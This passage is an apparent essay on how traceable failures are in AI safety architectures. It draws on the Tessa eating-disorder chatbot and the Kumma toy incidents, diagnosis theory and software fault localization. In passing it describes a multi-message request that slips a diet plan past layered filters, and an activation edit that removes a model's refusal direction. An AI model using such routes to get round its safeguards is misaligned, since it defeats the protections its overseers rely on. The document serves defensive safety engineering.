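# Failure localizability as a design criterion for AI safety architectures

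## Failures, components and four ways to make an AI system safe

Failure localizability is the degree to which people can trace a system's failure to the part, or the change, that caused it. Engineers have wanted this property since the first electronic computers, which used unreliable parts and needed diagnostics to locate the failed ones (Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*). Tracing failures is harder in AI systems, because much of what keeps them safe can lie inside a trained model that nobody knows how to take apart. When such a system does harm or refuses a harmless request, its overseers may be unable to identify the part at fault. Designers therefore have to decide how much that ability should count when they choose where to put the safeguards.

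In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was promoting a chatbot called Tessa to people with eating disorders. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder, tried it. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), Tessa soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Most people would find this advice unremarkable, but it was dangerous for Tessa's users. NEDA took the chatbot down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent in her screenshots.

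That stopped the harm but left open what to repair. The researchers who designed Tessa had built a rule-based program that could only pick from prewritten answers. Cass, the company that ran it, had since added a question-and-answer feature that could write new answers using generative AI. NEDA blamed this change and said that nobody had told the organization about it. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the feature. If NEDA is right about the cause, removing the feature and going back to the scripts looks like an easy repair.

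But NEDA had passed on an earlier complaint in October 2022, with screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks over a bag of chips. Eating disorder specialists try to discourage sorting foods this way. Rauws attributed the text to the scripted part of the program. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the original team, denied that her team had written it. If Rauws was right, removing the generative feature and trusting the scripts would have left a second source of bad advice in place.

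### Faults, failures and components

A failure is behaviour of the whole system that differs from what its makers or operators intended. With AI safeguards, it is usually either a missed block, where harmful content gets through, or a false refusal, where a safeguard stops something harmless. A fault is a defect that can lead to a failure, and it may lie in a component, a setting, a dataset or an interaction between parts.

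*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, places an error between a fault and a failure. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure later. A draft reply containing a calorie target would be an error, and it would lead to a failure only if it reached the user. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant, and it can stay dormant for a long time. Cass made its upgrade in 2022, and Maxwell had her conversation in the last days of May 2023. If the upgrade was the fault, an investigator who looked only at what had changed that week would have missed it.

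They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. The wording is deliberately cautious, because one can always ask for the cause of the cause. In the earlier paper, Avižienis and colleagues describe the concept of a fault as a way to stop that regress, at a point that depends on the viewpoint of whoever is asking. An engineer at Cass might stop at the generative feature. NEDA's managers would stop at a change they say they never approved, and a machine-learning researcher might go on to the diet advice in the text the model learned from. These answers are compatible, but they lead to quite different repairs. For an operator, the sensible place to stop is usually the first thing it can change.

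Avižienis and colleagues treat every component as a system with its own components, down to the level where the analyst chooses to stop. Tracing a failure requires a stricter definition: a component must have a boundary at which someone can record its inputs and outputs, and at which someone can replace it or switch it off. Tessa's question-and-answer feature could meet this definition, provided Cass kept records. A habit that a model picked up in training may be real, but it does not meet the definition.

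### From noticing a failure to repairing it

Handling a failure involves five separate tasks. Detection reveals that a failure has happened. Localization traces it to the component or change responsible, and containment keeps a fault in one component from damaging others. Explanation accounts for why that component behaved as it did. Repair changes something so that the failure does not come back. An operator can succeed at any of the first four tasks without succeeding at the next.

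Detecting a failure does not necessarily show which component caused it. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four AI toys for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, by buying them and talking to them. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported that one of the toys, a teddy bear called Kumma from the Singapore company FoloToy, gave details about how to find and light matches. Anyone listening could tell that something had gone wrong, but not whether the defect lay in the language model, in FoloToy's instructions to it or in a filter that should have caught the answer.

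In Tessa's case, a failure was localized but not contained. Rauws told Michigan Public that in early 2023 the chatbot gave an answer outside NEDA's guidelines, and Cass attributed that answer to the generative feature. He said Cass dealt with the answer "right away", but the feature was still running when Maxwell used the chatbot a few months later.

Cloud computing engineers routinely contain failures without knowing their cause. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, divides its data centres into zones that share no power supply or core network. All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018) describes how, if a service keeps its internal traffic within one zone, engineers can take the whole zone out of service when something goes wrong, without identifying the layer or component responsible. Customers can keep using the other zones, and engineers can look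 for the cause later.

Some failures can be explained but not repaired, as with the deep space probe hardware that Avižienis and colleagues mention. Engineers on the ground may understand a broken part perfectly well but have no way to replace it.

A developer can also repair a system before anyone has localized the failure. After the PIRG tests, FoloToy paused sales of Kumma, and OpenAI suspended the company as a developer. According to FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families*, the company then strengthened its rules on age-appropriate content, tightened its limits on topics, and updated safeguards in a cloud-based control layer. Futurism reported that the company also appeared to have replaced the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with GPT-5.1. PIRG then tested the bear again and found it "better behaved". Because the rules and apparently the model had both changed, the improvement does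 not show which had been at fault.

Parents may not care whether the new rules or GPT-5.1 stopped the old behaviour, but FoloToy should, because it will change models again some day. If the rules stopped it, FoloToy can replace the model without losing the fix, but if GPT-5.1 did, replacing it could bring the behaviour back. FoloToy says that system-level rules govern the bear's safety, whichever model it uses. It could have tested that fairly by running the old model with the new rules.

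Engineers use "fault isolation" for two of these jobs, locating a fault and containing it. In control engineering it means locating. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines it as determining a fault's kind, location and time of detection, once the fault has been detected. In software it usually means containing. AWS's *REL 10. How do you use fault isolation to protect your workload?* uses it to mean limiting a failure's impact to a defined boundary. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) confines untrusted code to its own region of memory, which works whether or not anyone ever learns what was wrong with the code. Avižienis and colleagues use the phrase differently again, to mean shutting the faulty part out of service after diagnosis has found the fault. "Localization"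 and "containment" are less elegant terms, but they are clearer.

### How to measure localizability

Tracing a failure is a matter of degree, and there are four things worth measuring.

One way localizations differ is in how small a part they identify. Investigators might trace a failure to the vendor's software, the question-and-answer feature, or a single document in the training data. Identifying a smaller part is generally more useful, unless the part is too small for anyone to act on.

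Accuracy is how often the named location is the right one, and it means little unless fineness is reported with it. An investigator who always answers "the chatbot" will always be right, but the answer is too broad to help. Random guessing among three components is right a third of the time, while among 10,000 training examples it is right once in 10,000, so a 60 per cent success rate would be mediocre in the first setting and remarkable in the second. Measuring accuracy also requires knowing the right answer. Experimenters can plant a fault themselves, which engineers call fault injection, and count how often a method finds it. After a real incident the true cause is often a matter of judgement, so evidence about accuracy has to come mostly from experiments.

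Another consideration is the time between detecting a failure and locating it well enough for people to act, which is separate from the time needed to contain it. NEDA took Tessa down in less than a day. Someone had removed the snack advice soon after a complaint about it, but its source was still in dispute in June 2023, about eight months after that complaint.

The last measure is whether an outsider can check the answer. Rauws would not give details of the off-guideline reply from early 2023 because, he said, Cass's privacy policy required the user's approval. NEDA's chief executive said she did not know which reply he meant. The public therefore has only Cass's word for where that fault lay. Companies sometimes publish a postmortem, a written account of an incident, its causes and the repairs. To check its conclusions, outsiders need the underlying records or some way to rerun the case,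 but those records may contain conversations that users would want kept private.

None of the four measures depends on how often the system fails. A design that fails every day could do well on all four, and better than one that fails once in ten years but leaves its operators unable to tell what went wrong. Much of what remains to be settled is whether localizability deserves its own weight alongside the number of failures.

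### Where a safeguard can sit

Most of the systems discussed here are built around a large language model, a program that produces text a small piece at a time. Its weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input, layer by layer, to produce the next piece of text; they are lost unless someone saves them. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's words. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. A classifier is a model that returns a label or a score rather than prose, such as the probability that a message asks for help with a weapon. Whoever runs the classifier sets the threshold score that triggers a block.

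Engineers disagree about whether safeguards belong inside the model or around it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, a two-page position paper with no experiments, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for putting them around it. They would treat the AI parts of a system as untrusted black boxes and have something else check them while they run. They observe that when a product relies mainly on a language model, people tend to expect the protection to go into the model too. They think this protection is bound to be imperfect because such a model has huge numbers of individually rare defects. However, they concede that checking an AI system's output will often take more AI, which may be as hard to inspect as the system it checks.

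Layered external filters follow this advice most directly. An external filter is a separate program or model that screens what enters or leaves the main model. It can be as simple as a list of banned words or as complex as a second language model. Operators often place several in a row, so that harmful content has to get past all of them. Each filter can log the text it received, the score it gave, the threshold it used and its decision. The operator can switch a filter off by routing traffic past it, without changing the main model.

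A constitutional classifier occupies the same position but is built differently. The developers write rules about what is allowed and what is forbidden (the "constitution"), have a language model generate synthetic examples of both, and train a classifier on them. The rules, the examples generated from each rule and the training run that used them form a second record alongside the running log. A wrong decision might come from a badly written rule, a gap in the examples or the classifier's failure to learn from them. The operator can bypass the classifier like any other filter, or amend a rule and retrain it.

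Fine-tuned behaviour is behaviour that further training has put into the main model's weights. The usual example is refusing dangerous requests. Developers show the model many such requests together with the refusals they want, or reward it for refusing, until it also refuses dangerous requests that were not in its training. While the system runs, this safeguard leaves no record of its own, because a refusal comes from the same computation as any other reply, with no separate score or threshold. Developers can keep the training data, the settings, and copies of the weights from before and after training. But they have no separate switch for the refusals, and restoring the earlier weights also removes everything else that the same training added. In the strict sense, then, the whole model is a component but the refusal habit is not. The training run is a change that developers can undo, so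 a definition of localizability has to cover changes as well as parts.

An activation edit alters a model's activations while it runs, with the aim of shifting one behaviour, but leaves the weights unchanged. It uses a "direction" *v* that researchers have linked to the behaviour, such as refusing. This direction is a list of numbers with the same length as *h*, the list of activations at some layer. One common edit replaces *h* with *h* + *αv*, where the number *α* sets the strength and sign of the change. Another removes the part of *h* that lies along *v* by computing *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, with *v* scaled to length one. The operator can record *h* before and after, and can switch the edit off by setting *α* to zero or skipping the subtraction, so by that test the edit has a clean boundary. But the record consists of thousands of numbers rather than the readable sentences in a filter's log,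 and every later layer of the model computes with the altered activations.

### A chatbot with three layers

Suppose a charity like NEDA rebuilds its chatbot with three safeguards in sequence. An input filter blocks requests for diet plans. Messages that pass go to a language model fine-tuned to decline requests for weight-loss advice. An output filter then blocks any draft reply that contains a calorie target or a goal weight. Both filters are classifiers with a threshold. When either filter blocks something, the user sees a short apology, and the model has learned to decline in almost the same words.

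A missed block in this system requires the input filter to pass a harmful message, the model to answer it, and the output filter to pass the draft. A false refusal requires only one layer to make a mistake, since any layer can end the exchange by itself. If a father asks how to cook for a daughter recovering from anorexia and gets an apology instead of an answer, he cannot tell which layer produced it.

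The charity can see more, depending on what it stored. A full log would hold the message, the input filter's score, the model's draft, the output filter's score and the version of each layer at the time. Diagnosability is the formal term for whether such records are enough to tell the possible faults apart. The charity can also run experiments. In an ablation, it disables one layer and checks whether the failure goes away. In a replay, it reruns the recorded case with one component changed, such as last month's input filter instead of this month's. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single replay may differ from the original by chance, and a careful operator runs it many times.

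An interaction failure, which components or changes produce in combination though each looked sound alone, is hard to localize however good the log is. For example, a user might ask, over five messages, what a sensible breakfast looks like, then lunch, then dinner, then how to make each a little smaller. No message asks for a diet plan, so the input filter passes them all. The model gives a reasonable answer each time, and no draft contains a calorie target. By the end the user has a diet plan, though every layer did what its makers had tested it to do. Bloomfield and Rushby warn of something close to this when they ask designers to consider complexity and coupling as well as faulty parts. The charity could prevent a repeat by changing any of the layers, for instance by having the output filter screen the whole conversation, but the success of that change would not show that the output filter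 had been the faulty part.

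## When a fault can be traced in principle

Engineers can sometimes work out before a system runs whether its records will let them trace a fault. They have two main theories for this. In the theory of discrete event systems, a machine produces a string of events, and an observer who sees only some of them tries to infer the rest. In model-based diagnosis, a machine is a set of connected parts, and an engineer works out which parts must have misbehaved to produce the observed result. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) describes the event-based methods as reconstructing every history that fits the observations, while the standard theory of model-based diagnosis mainly covers static systems. Both theories need a description of how the machine behaves when it works. A charity can write one for a filter that looks for calorie targets, but nobody can yet write one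 for the inside of a language model.

### Diagnosability and isolatability

Ritsuka and Rudie (2022), in *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems*, trace the event-based theory to a 1995 paper by Meera Sampath and colleagues. Some engineers use "diagnosability" to cover the whole process of identifying a fault. Cao, Shu and Lin (2023), in *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems*, separate detection from localization.

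Let *L* be the set of all event strings that the system can produce, and let *P* be the operation that erases from a string every event the observer cannot see. Let *F* be the set of fault events, divided into types *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on. The faults themselves are invisible, since a visible one would be trivial to diagnose. The system is diagnosable if there is a number *n* such that, for every string *s* that ends in a fault and every continuation *t* of at least *n* events,

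> every *w* in *L* with *P*(*w*) = *P*(*st*) contains an event from *F*.

Once *n* more events have followed a fault, every history that could have produced the same observations includes a fault, so the observer can be certain that one occurred.

The system is isolatable if, for each type *i*, there is a number *nᵢ* such that, for every *s* that ends in a fault of type *i* and every continuation *t* of at least *nᵢ* events,

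> every *w* in *L* with *P*(*w*) = *P*(*st*) contains an event from *Fᵢ*.

Now the possible histories agree on what broke as well.

The charity's chatbot can be diagnosable without being isolatable. Take just its two filters, and suppose that every message is harmless and that at most one filter ever breaks. The user sees a question go in (*q*) and either an answer (*a*) or an apology (*x*) come out. Out of sight, the input filter may break (*f*₁) or the output filter may break (*f*₂). From then on, the broken filter blocks every exchange (*b*₁ or *b*₂). Here are two possible histories:

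> *q a f*₁ *q b*₁ *x*
>
> *q a f*₂ *q b*₂ *x*

In both, the user sees *q a q x*. Healthy filters never produce an apology here, so within three events of either fault the user knows that a filter has broken. The system is therefore diagnosable, with *n* = 3. But it is not isolatable, because the two histories look identical however many questions the user asks. The charity can fix this by logging the blocks, without changing either filter. The observations then become *q a q b*₁ *x* and *q a q b*₂ *x*, and anyone reading the log can tell which filter broke two events after the fault.

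Intervening in a system can substitute for keeping a log. Cao and colleagues design a supervisor that leaves the system alone until it detects a fault, then forces or disables events until it can tell which type of fault occurred. They use control because observation alone often cannot distinguish the types. The charity could switch off the input filter and ask another harmless question. An answer would mean that the input filter had broken, and an apology would point to the output filter. This test requires a system built so that the input filter can be switched off. In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) complained that designers often ignore diagnosability and design the controller separately from the diagnostic part, which can make faults harder to diagnose. They proposed designing the two together.

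The bound *n* matters in practice. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), uses a looser definition, under which the observer must eventually learn of the fault but there is no limit on how long this takes. One of its example systems meets this definition but not the bounded one, because it can look healthy for arbitrarily long after an error. A dormant fault can behave like this, and an operator who deletes logs after ninety days may destroy the evidence before the first symptom. In another example, the faulty and healthy runs look the same forever, so keeping the logs would not help. In a third, the only sign of the fault is a step at which the observer sees nothing. A missing log entry can also be evidence, provided somebody knows that an entry was due.

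Logs may also be split between different companies. Ritsuka and Rudie consider several observers who each see only some of the events, and a rule that combines their verdicts. No algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether the observers can be sure of catching the fault in time. For a single observer, Cao and colleagues cite reasonably fast algorithms that check diagnosability. Small cases with split logs may still be solvable by hand, but an operator whose filter vendor and model host keep separate records has good reason to combine them.

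### Conflict sets and minimal diagnoses

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, starts from a description of the system, a list of its components and an observation. For each component *c*, the description says how it behaves if it is not abnormal:

> ¬AB(*c*) → normal behaviour of *c*

The analyst can use a model that does not specify how a broken component behaves. Hipler, Leucker and Rodler (2026) call this a weak-fault model in *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA*. It suits safeguards because nobody could list all the ways a filter might fail.

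If the observation contradicts the assumption that every component is normal, at least one component is faulty. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be normal, given the observation. A diagnosis is a set of components that removes the contradiction when its members are assumed abnormal and all others normal, and no proper subset of it does the same. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set contains at least one component from every conflict set, and it is minimal if removing any component would leave some conflict set unrepresented.

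He illustrates this with a device made of three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier (M1, M2 and M3) multiplies 3 by 2. Adder A1 adds the results of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3. Both adders should show 12, but A1 shows 10.

The set {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict set, because if all three worked, A1 would show 12. The set {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a conflict set, because M2 must have put out 4 if M1 and A1 work, but 6 if M3 and A2 work. The minimal hitting sets are {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}, so there are four rival diagnoses. Reiter considers the single-component diagnoses more likely because components normally fail independently of one another.

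To choose among them, an engineer can measure at a boundary inside the device. If M1's output is 6, that rules out {M1} and leaves {A1} and the two pairs. If M2's output is also 6, only {A1} is left. A measurement does not always shorten the list. If the engineer had measured M2 first and read 5, four new diagnoses, each with three faulty components, would have replaced the original four.

### Missed blocks and false refusals

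Reiter's method gives very different results for the two ways in which the charity's chatbot can fail.

Suppose a user asks for a 1,200-calorie diet plan and gets one. A working input filter would have blocked the request, a working model would have declined it, and a working output filter would have blocked the draft. Each layer contradicts the observation all by itself, so the conflict sets are {input filter}, {model} and {output filter}. The only set that hits all of them contains all three layers. The charity therefore has a single, certain diagnosis without opening a log, but it names every layer. (The input filter gets off only if the request was harmless and the model volunteered the calorie target.)

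Quantifying blame does not help either. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) assigns each component in a diagnosis a responsibility of 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other components that must be faulty along with it. A component that could be the only faulty one scores 1, but here every layer scores 1/3, so the scores do not single out any layer.

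The charity needs to know which layer to repair, since correcting any one of them would have stopped the diet plan. Suppose both filters block at a score of 0.80, and the log shows that the input filter gave the request 0.78 while the output filter gave the draft 0.05. Lowering the input filter's threshold to 0.75 would block this request but also some harmless messages, which the charity could count by rerunning a week of ordinary traffic.

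Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, developed a more systematic way to choose. They had people simulate fixes to one component at a time in a program that writes captions for images, then measured how much the whole system improved. An operator could do much the same with a few hundred missed blocks, but it should simulate fixes that it could really make. A perfect version of almost any layer would stop almost every missed block, so the comparison would barely distinguish between layers.

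Now suppose that the father asks how to cook for his daughter and gets an apology instead of an answer. He would have got an answer if all three layers had worked, so the three layers form one conflict set. A fault in any one of them would explain the apology, which gives three rival diagnoses with one faulty layer each. Here each further record can help to decide between them. The table traces a case in which the output filter blocked a good recipe and compares it with the diet plan.

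| What the charity has on record | Suspects for the false refusal | Faulty layers in the missed block |
|---|---|---|
| The reply on the user's screen | Input filter, model or output filter | All three |
| Also the input filter's decision | Model or output filter | All three |
| Also the output filter's decision | Model or output filter | All three |
| Also the model's draft | Output filter | All three |

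A list of decisions shows which layer fired, which is often enough, but it doesn't show whether the layer was right to fire. If the model had answered the father with a calorie target for his daughter, the output filter would have been right to block the draft, and the fault would lie in the model. Reading the stored draft settles whether the block was correct, and also shows when the model itself declined.

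Tracing the refusal may not be enough to end it. If the input filter blocked the father's question, the model and the output filter never processed it, and either could still cause a refusal after the charity repairs the input filter. Replaying the question with the input filter switched off would show this before the repair. A false refusal may therefore need as many as three repairs, even though one fault is enough to cause it. A missed block requires faults in all three components, so repairing any one of them is enough to prevent it.

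### Where the assumptions give way

These results depend on a complete list of what can break. Reiter concedes that his theory cannot handle bridge faults, which are accidental connections between two wires, because it needs a fixed list of components that might fail. In a small circuit example, Bertossi lets the gates be faulty but not the wires between them, and calls this a modelling choice. In the chatbot, the wires correspond to the code that carries text from one layer to the next. Suppose this code sends only the first 500 words of a message to the input filter but sends the full message to the model, and a user's harmful request comes at word 600. An engineer using the analysis above would wrongly conclude that the filter was faulty, when it did not receive the request. The engineer could avoid this mistake by adding the code to the list, or by storing the text exactly as the filter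 received it.

Cao and colleagues also assume that no run contains more than one type of fault, because the type would otherwise be ambiguous. A missed block violates this assumption.

Reiter's preference for single faults depends on components failing independently, which safeguards may well not do. If both filters learned from the same examples, they are likely to miss the same requests, and the fault to fix is a gap in those examples. A minimal diagnosis would still include only the filters, because faults in the filters are enough to explain the observation.

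Checking the layers against each other has a similar weakness. The tests for self-driving cars in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) include comparing the obstacles detected by a laser sensor with those detected by a camera. But *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) points out that several faulty units can give wrong results that agree. Similarly, if two filters both pass a diet plan, comparing their decisions won't reveal a fault.

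The theories also need a specification for each component. The charity's output filter has a fairly good one, which is to block any draft that contains a calorie target or a goal weight. The input filter has to block "requests for diet plans", but reasonable people could disagree about whether a question about breakfast is one. Learned classifiers are harder still to specify because their makers expect some errors. If the charity accepted a filter knowing that it would wrongly block one harmless message in a hundred, it is unclear whether the filter is abnormal when it does so, and Reiter's theory requires a yes or no answer.

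*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses an example from the captioning program that Nushi and colleagues studied. Given a photograph with no blender in it, the program wrote "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The component that detects objects had reported a blender, but with fairly low confidence. The language model had built a plausible sentence from the detected words and ranked it only 108th out of 500. The last component, which picks the final caption, chose that sentence despite the low score for "blender". All three contributed, and it is hard to say which of them broke a rule. An engineer can still estimate which repair would help most, or rank the suspected components statistically over many runs, but neither method shows that one component was at fault.

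Failures that arise only in combination are the hardest to trace. In the five-message conversation that added up to a diet plan, every layer met its specification. The log is therefore consistent with all three layers working normally, and Reiter's method returns the empty set, meaning that nothing is faulty. The charity could add a rule that no conversation may produce a diet plan. But the observation would then contradict the rule whichever layers were assumed faulty, and Reiter proves that no diagnosis exists in such a case. A weaker rule, that no plan can emerge while all three layers work, gives three competing diagnoses, each with one faulty layer. The analyst cannot choose among them by checking more records, because each layer's own record is in order. Some accident theorists reject the search for a faulty component altogether.

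The charity can make this kind of failure traceable by specifying that the output filter must screen whole conversations. If another plan then gets through in five harmless-looking pieces, the fault will be in the output filter. Designers can make some interaction failures traceable by giving one component the job of preventing them, but they have to think of the interaction first.

### Behaviour stored in weights

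The language model as a whole fits these theories reasonably well. It has a boundary, the charity can store its drafts, and "decline requests for weight-loss advice" is a usable specification. A log can therefore show that the model was the layer that declined the father's request. An engineer gets much less help in finding which part of the model was responsible.

Developers who run a model themselves can record every activation, which gives them a far better view than most engineers have of a machine. But nobody can write a description of how a particular weight, or almost any group of weights, should behave when the model is working. If the system description contains no sentence about a part, that part cannot belong to any minimal conflict set, so Reiter's method can never identify it, even when it caused the failure.

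There is also no list of possible faults, because refusal is not a separate part of the model and developers cannot say in advance which parts might make it go wrong. The assumption about combinations is also doubtful, because training adjusts many weights together, and a needless refusal may depend on their combined effect rather than on any single faulty weight.

Randomness weakens the evidence further. A model that picks its words partly by chance may refuse the father at two o'clock and answer him at three. Hipler and colleagues allow for faults that come and go by attaching a time to each suspicion, but this makes evidence from different times harder to combine. Suppose Monday's log shows that either the input filter or the model caused a false refusal, and Tuesday's shows that either the model or the output filter caused another. If faults are permanent, a fault in the model alone would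 explain both, but if they come and go, the input filter may have failed on Monday and the output filter on Tuesday.

Learned filters have weights too, so tracing also tends to stop at their boundaries. An engineer can tell from a log that a constitutional classifier blocked the father's question, but not whether its rules, examples or training caused the error. The arithmetic of an activation edit is specified exactly, but the specification does not cover what the later layers do with the result. An engineer can therefore check the sum and still not know why the model then refused to give a recipe.

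Developers have a list of the changes they made to the model, and they can specify that a model that answered the father's question before a training run should still answer it afterwards. They can find the run after which refusals became common by asking each saved copy of the model the question many times. That narrows the cause to one run, though the run may have used thousands of examples.

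## Locating and containing faults in software and in teams of AI agents

Reiter's method requires a description of how each working part behaves, but spectrum-based fault localization, a method used by software engineers, does not. Engineers run a program many times, record which parts each run used, and look for parts that appear more often in failing runs than in passing ones. The record of what ran is called the "spectrum", or coverage. Testing usually collects this record anyway, so the method tends to add less overhead than other debugging techniques, as de Souza, Chaim and Kon (2016) note in their survey, *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization*.

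### Scoring the parts

Engineers have proposed many formulas for turning the record into a suspicion score. Tarantula and Ochiai are two of the best known. For a part *s*, let failed(*s*) and passed(*s*) be the numbers of failing and passing runs that used it. Then

> Tarantula(*s*) = [failed(*s*) / totalfailed] / [failed(*s*) / totalfailed + passed(*s*) / totalpassed]
>
> Ochiai(*s*) = failed(*s*) / √(totalfailed × [failed(*s*) + passed(*s*)])

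Tarantula scores a part of a program by comparing the share of failing runs that used it with the share of passing runs that used it. Ochiai also lowers a part's score if some failing runs never used it.

Suppose the charity's chatbot gains two tools, a recipe lookup and a cups-to-grams converter, which the model can call when it needs them. The charity runs 20 test conversations. Four end in a harmful reply and 16 go well.

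| Part | Failing runs that used it (of 4) | Passing runs that used it (of 16) | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe lookup | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Unit converter | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Language model | 4 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

For the lookup, Tarantula gives 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80 and Ochiai gives 4 / √(4 × 8) = 0.71. The language model ran in every conversation, so Tarantula gives it 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 and Ochiai gives it 4 / √(4 × 20) = 0.45. Tarantula ranks the converter first because it never ran in a conversation that went well, even though the converter cannot have caused two of the four failures. Ochiai ranks the converter and the lookup equally.

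An engineer would probably inspect the lookup first, but that might waste time. Perhaps its recipes are fine, and the model adds a calorie target whenever it receives a recipe. The fault would then be in the model, and the lookup would only trigger it. The model's score of 0.50 does not rule this out, because Tarantula gives 0.50 to any part that runs every time, whether or not it is faulty. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (Smytzek and Zeller, 2026) gives the example of a small program that finds the middle of three numbers. Three of its lines ran in every test, and all three scored exactly 0.50.

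For this reason coverage cannot locate a fault inside a model's weights. In a standard language model every weight takes part in every reply, so here all of the billions of weights would score 0.50 and 0.45, and more test conversations would not break the tie. Mixture-of-experts models send each piece of text through only some of their blocks of weights, which makes coverage slightly more informative, but most of the blocks are likely to run over a long reply.

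### Real bugs and the people who fix them

Even in ordinary programs, coverage is a weaker guide to faults than early tests suggested. *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017) compared seven techniques on 310 real bugs from open-source Java programs and on 2,995 artificial bugs, made by altering the statements that programmers had corrected to fix the real ones. Five of the techniques were coverage formulas, including Tarantula and Ochiai. The other two, Metallaxis and MUSE, alter one statement at a time and check whether the test results change, which loosely resembles ablation.

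Each technique ranks statements from most to least suspicious. Pearson and colleagues divided the faulty statement's rank by the number of statements, so a lower score is better. On the artificial bugs, Metallaxis did best with a mean of 0.043, ahead of Ochiai at 0.051 and Tarantula at 0.057. On the real bugs, Metallaxis worsened to 0.075, while Ochiai scored 0.041 and Tarantula 0.043, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pearson and colleagues also checked ten comparisons that earlier studies had reported, and found that seven held up on the artificial bugs but none did on the real ones.

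Part of the explanation is that a technique that alters statements can sometimes exactly undo an artificial bug, for example by turning a minus sign back into a plus. Almost no real bug can be fixed by a single change of that kind. Measuring localizability with planted faults may therefore be misleading, because the method that performs best on them may not perform best on faults that arise naturally.

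About three quarters of fixes for real bugs touch several statements, and 30 per cent only add missing code, so none of the existing statements is wrong. For those bugs, Pearson and colleagues had to work out by hand where a programmer could have put the missing code. The best formula's mean score was 0.040 for reaching any one of a bug's faulty statements, but reaching all of them took at least 0.191. In a program of 10,000 statements, those scores are the 400th and 1,910th places on the list. Most earlier papers had concentrated on the choice of formula, but it explained at most 2 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between the bugs.

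If the formula matters so little, a better record of each test run might help more. Coverage shows whether a line ran, but not what values its variables held or whether a condition was true or false. Those values and outcomes are closer to what a developer can record from a language model, where the weights are the same on every run but the activations differ. Smytzek and Zeller tested the idea on 310 real bugs from 20 Python projects, registering their plan before computing any results. For each bug, they recorded many such features of every test run and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell the failing runs from the passing ones. They then gave more weight in the ranking to lines linked to the features that the forest relied on.

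Averaged over five formulas, the extra features raised the share of bugs for which the faulty line ranked first only from 15.3 to 16.1 per cent. Random weights did slightly better than the forest's, at 17.3 per cent. When Smytzek and Zeller gave the faulty lines the highest possible weight, the figure rose to 49.4 per cent, so their procedure could have used better weights if the forest had produced them.

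The random forest had too little data to learn from. For 72 per cent of the bugs, only one test failed, while the median bug had 62,425 features. Many features will differ between one failing run and a handful of passing ones, and those runs don't show which ones matter. Even on bugs with at least three failing runs, retraining the forest with a different random seed changed almost all of its 20 top-ranked features. Many features also marked where the failure became visible, which may be far from the line that needs fixing.

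Smytzek and Zeller then trained a single ranking model on bugs from other projects to learn which kinds of evidence tend to appear near a fault. It ranked the faulty line first for 29.0 per cent of bugs and in the top ten for 67.9 per cent, up from 47.3 per cent. They designed this experiment after seeing the results of the first, so it should be repeated on new bugs. A developer who compares the activations behind one bad reply with those behind a few good ones has much the same problem, with even more numbers. An archive of diagnosed failures could help that developer more than a more detailed record of the latest failure.

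In 2011 Chris Parnin and Alessandro Orso had programmers do two debugging tasks with and without a tool that ranked suspicious statements. According to Smytzek and Zeller's summary, they found that a ranked list does not by itself make developers faster. Scores like the ones above are calculated as if programmers worked down the list in order and stopped at the fault, which real programmers do not do. De Souza and colleagues report that studies with programmers are scarce and that software companies rarely use these tools. Most programmers still debug with print statements and breakpoints, much as they did in the 1960s.

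The same could happen with the charity's log. Seeing the blocked draft beside the filter's decision would probably save an engineer more time than knowing the fault's location more precisely.

### Which agent failed, and at which step

Teams of AI agents are a better test of whether boundaries between components make failures traceable. An agent here is a language model with a role, some tools and permission to act. In a team, one agent might plan while another searches the web and a third reads files. Each agent has a name, and the log records which one acted at each step.

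Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures by 127 teams of AI agents. The tasks were questions that required steps such as searching the web and reading files. Of the failures, 126 came from teams that an algorithm had assembled, one for each question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by hand.

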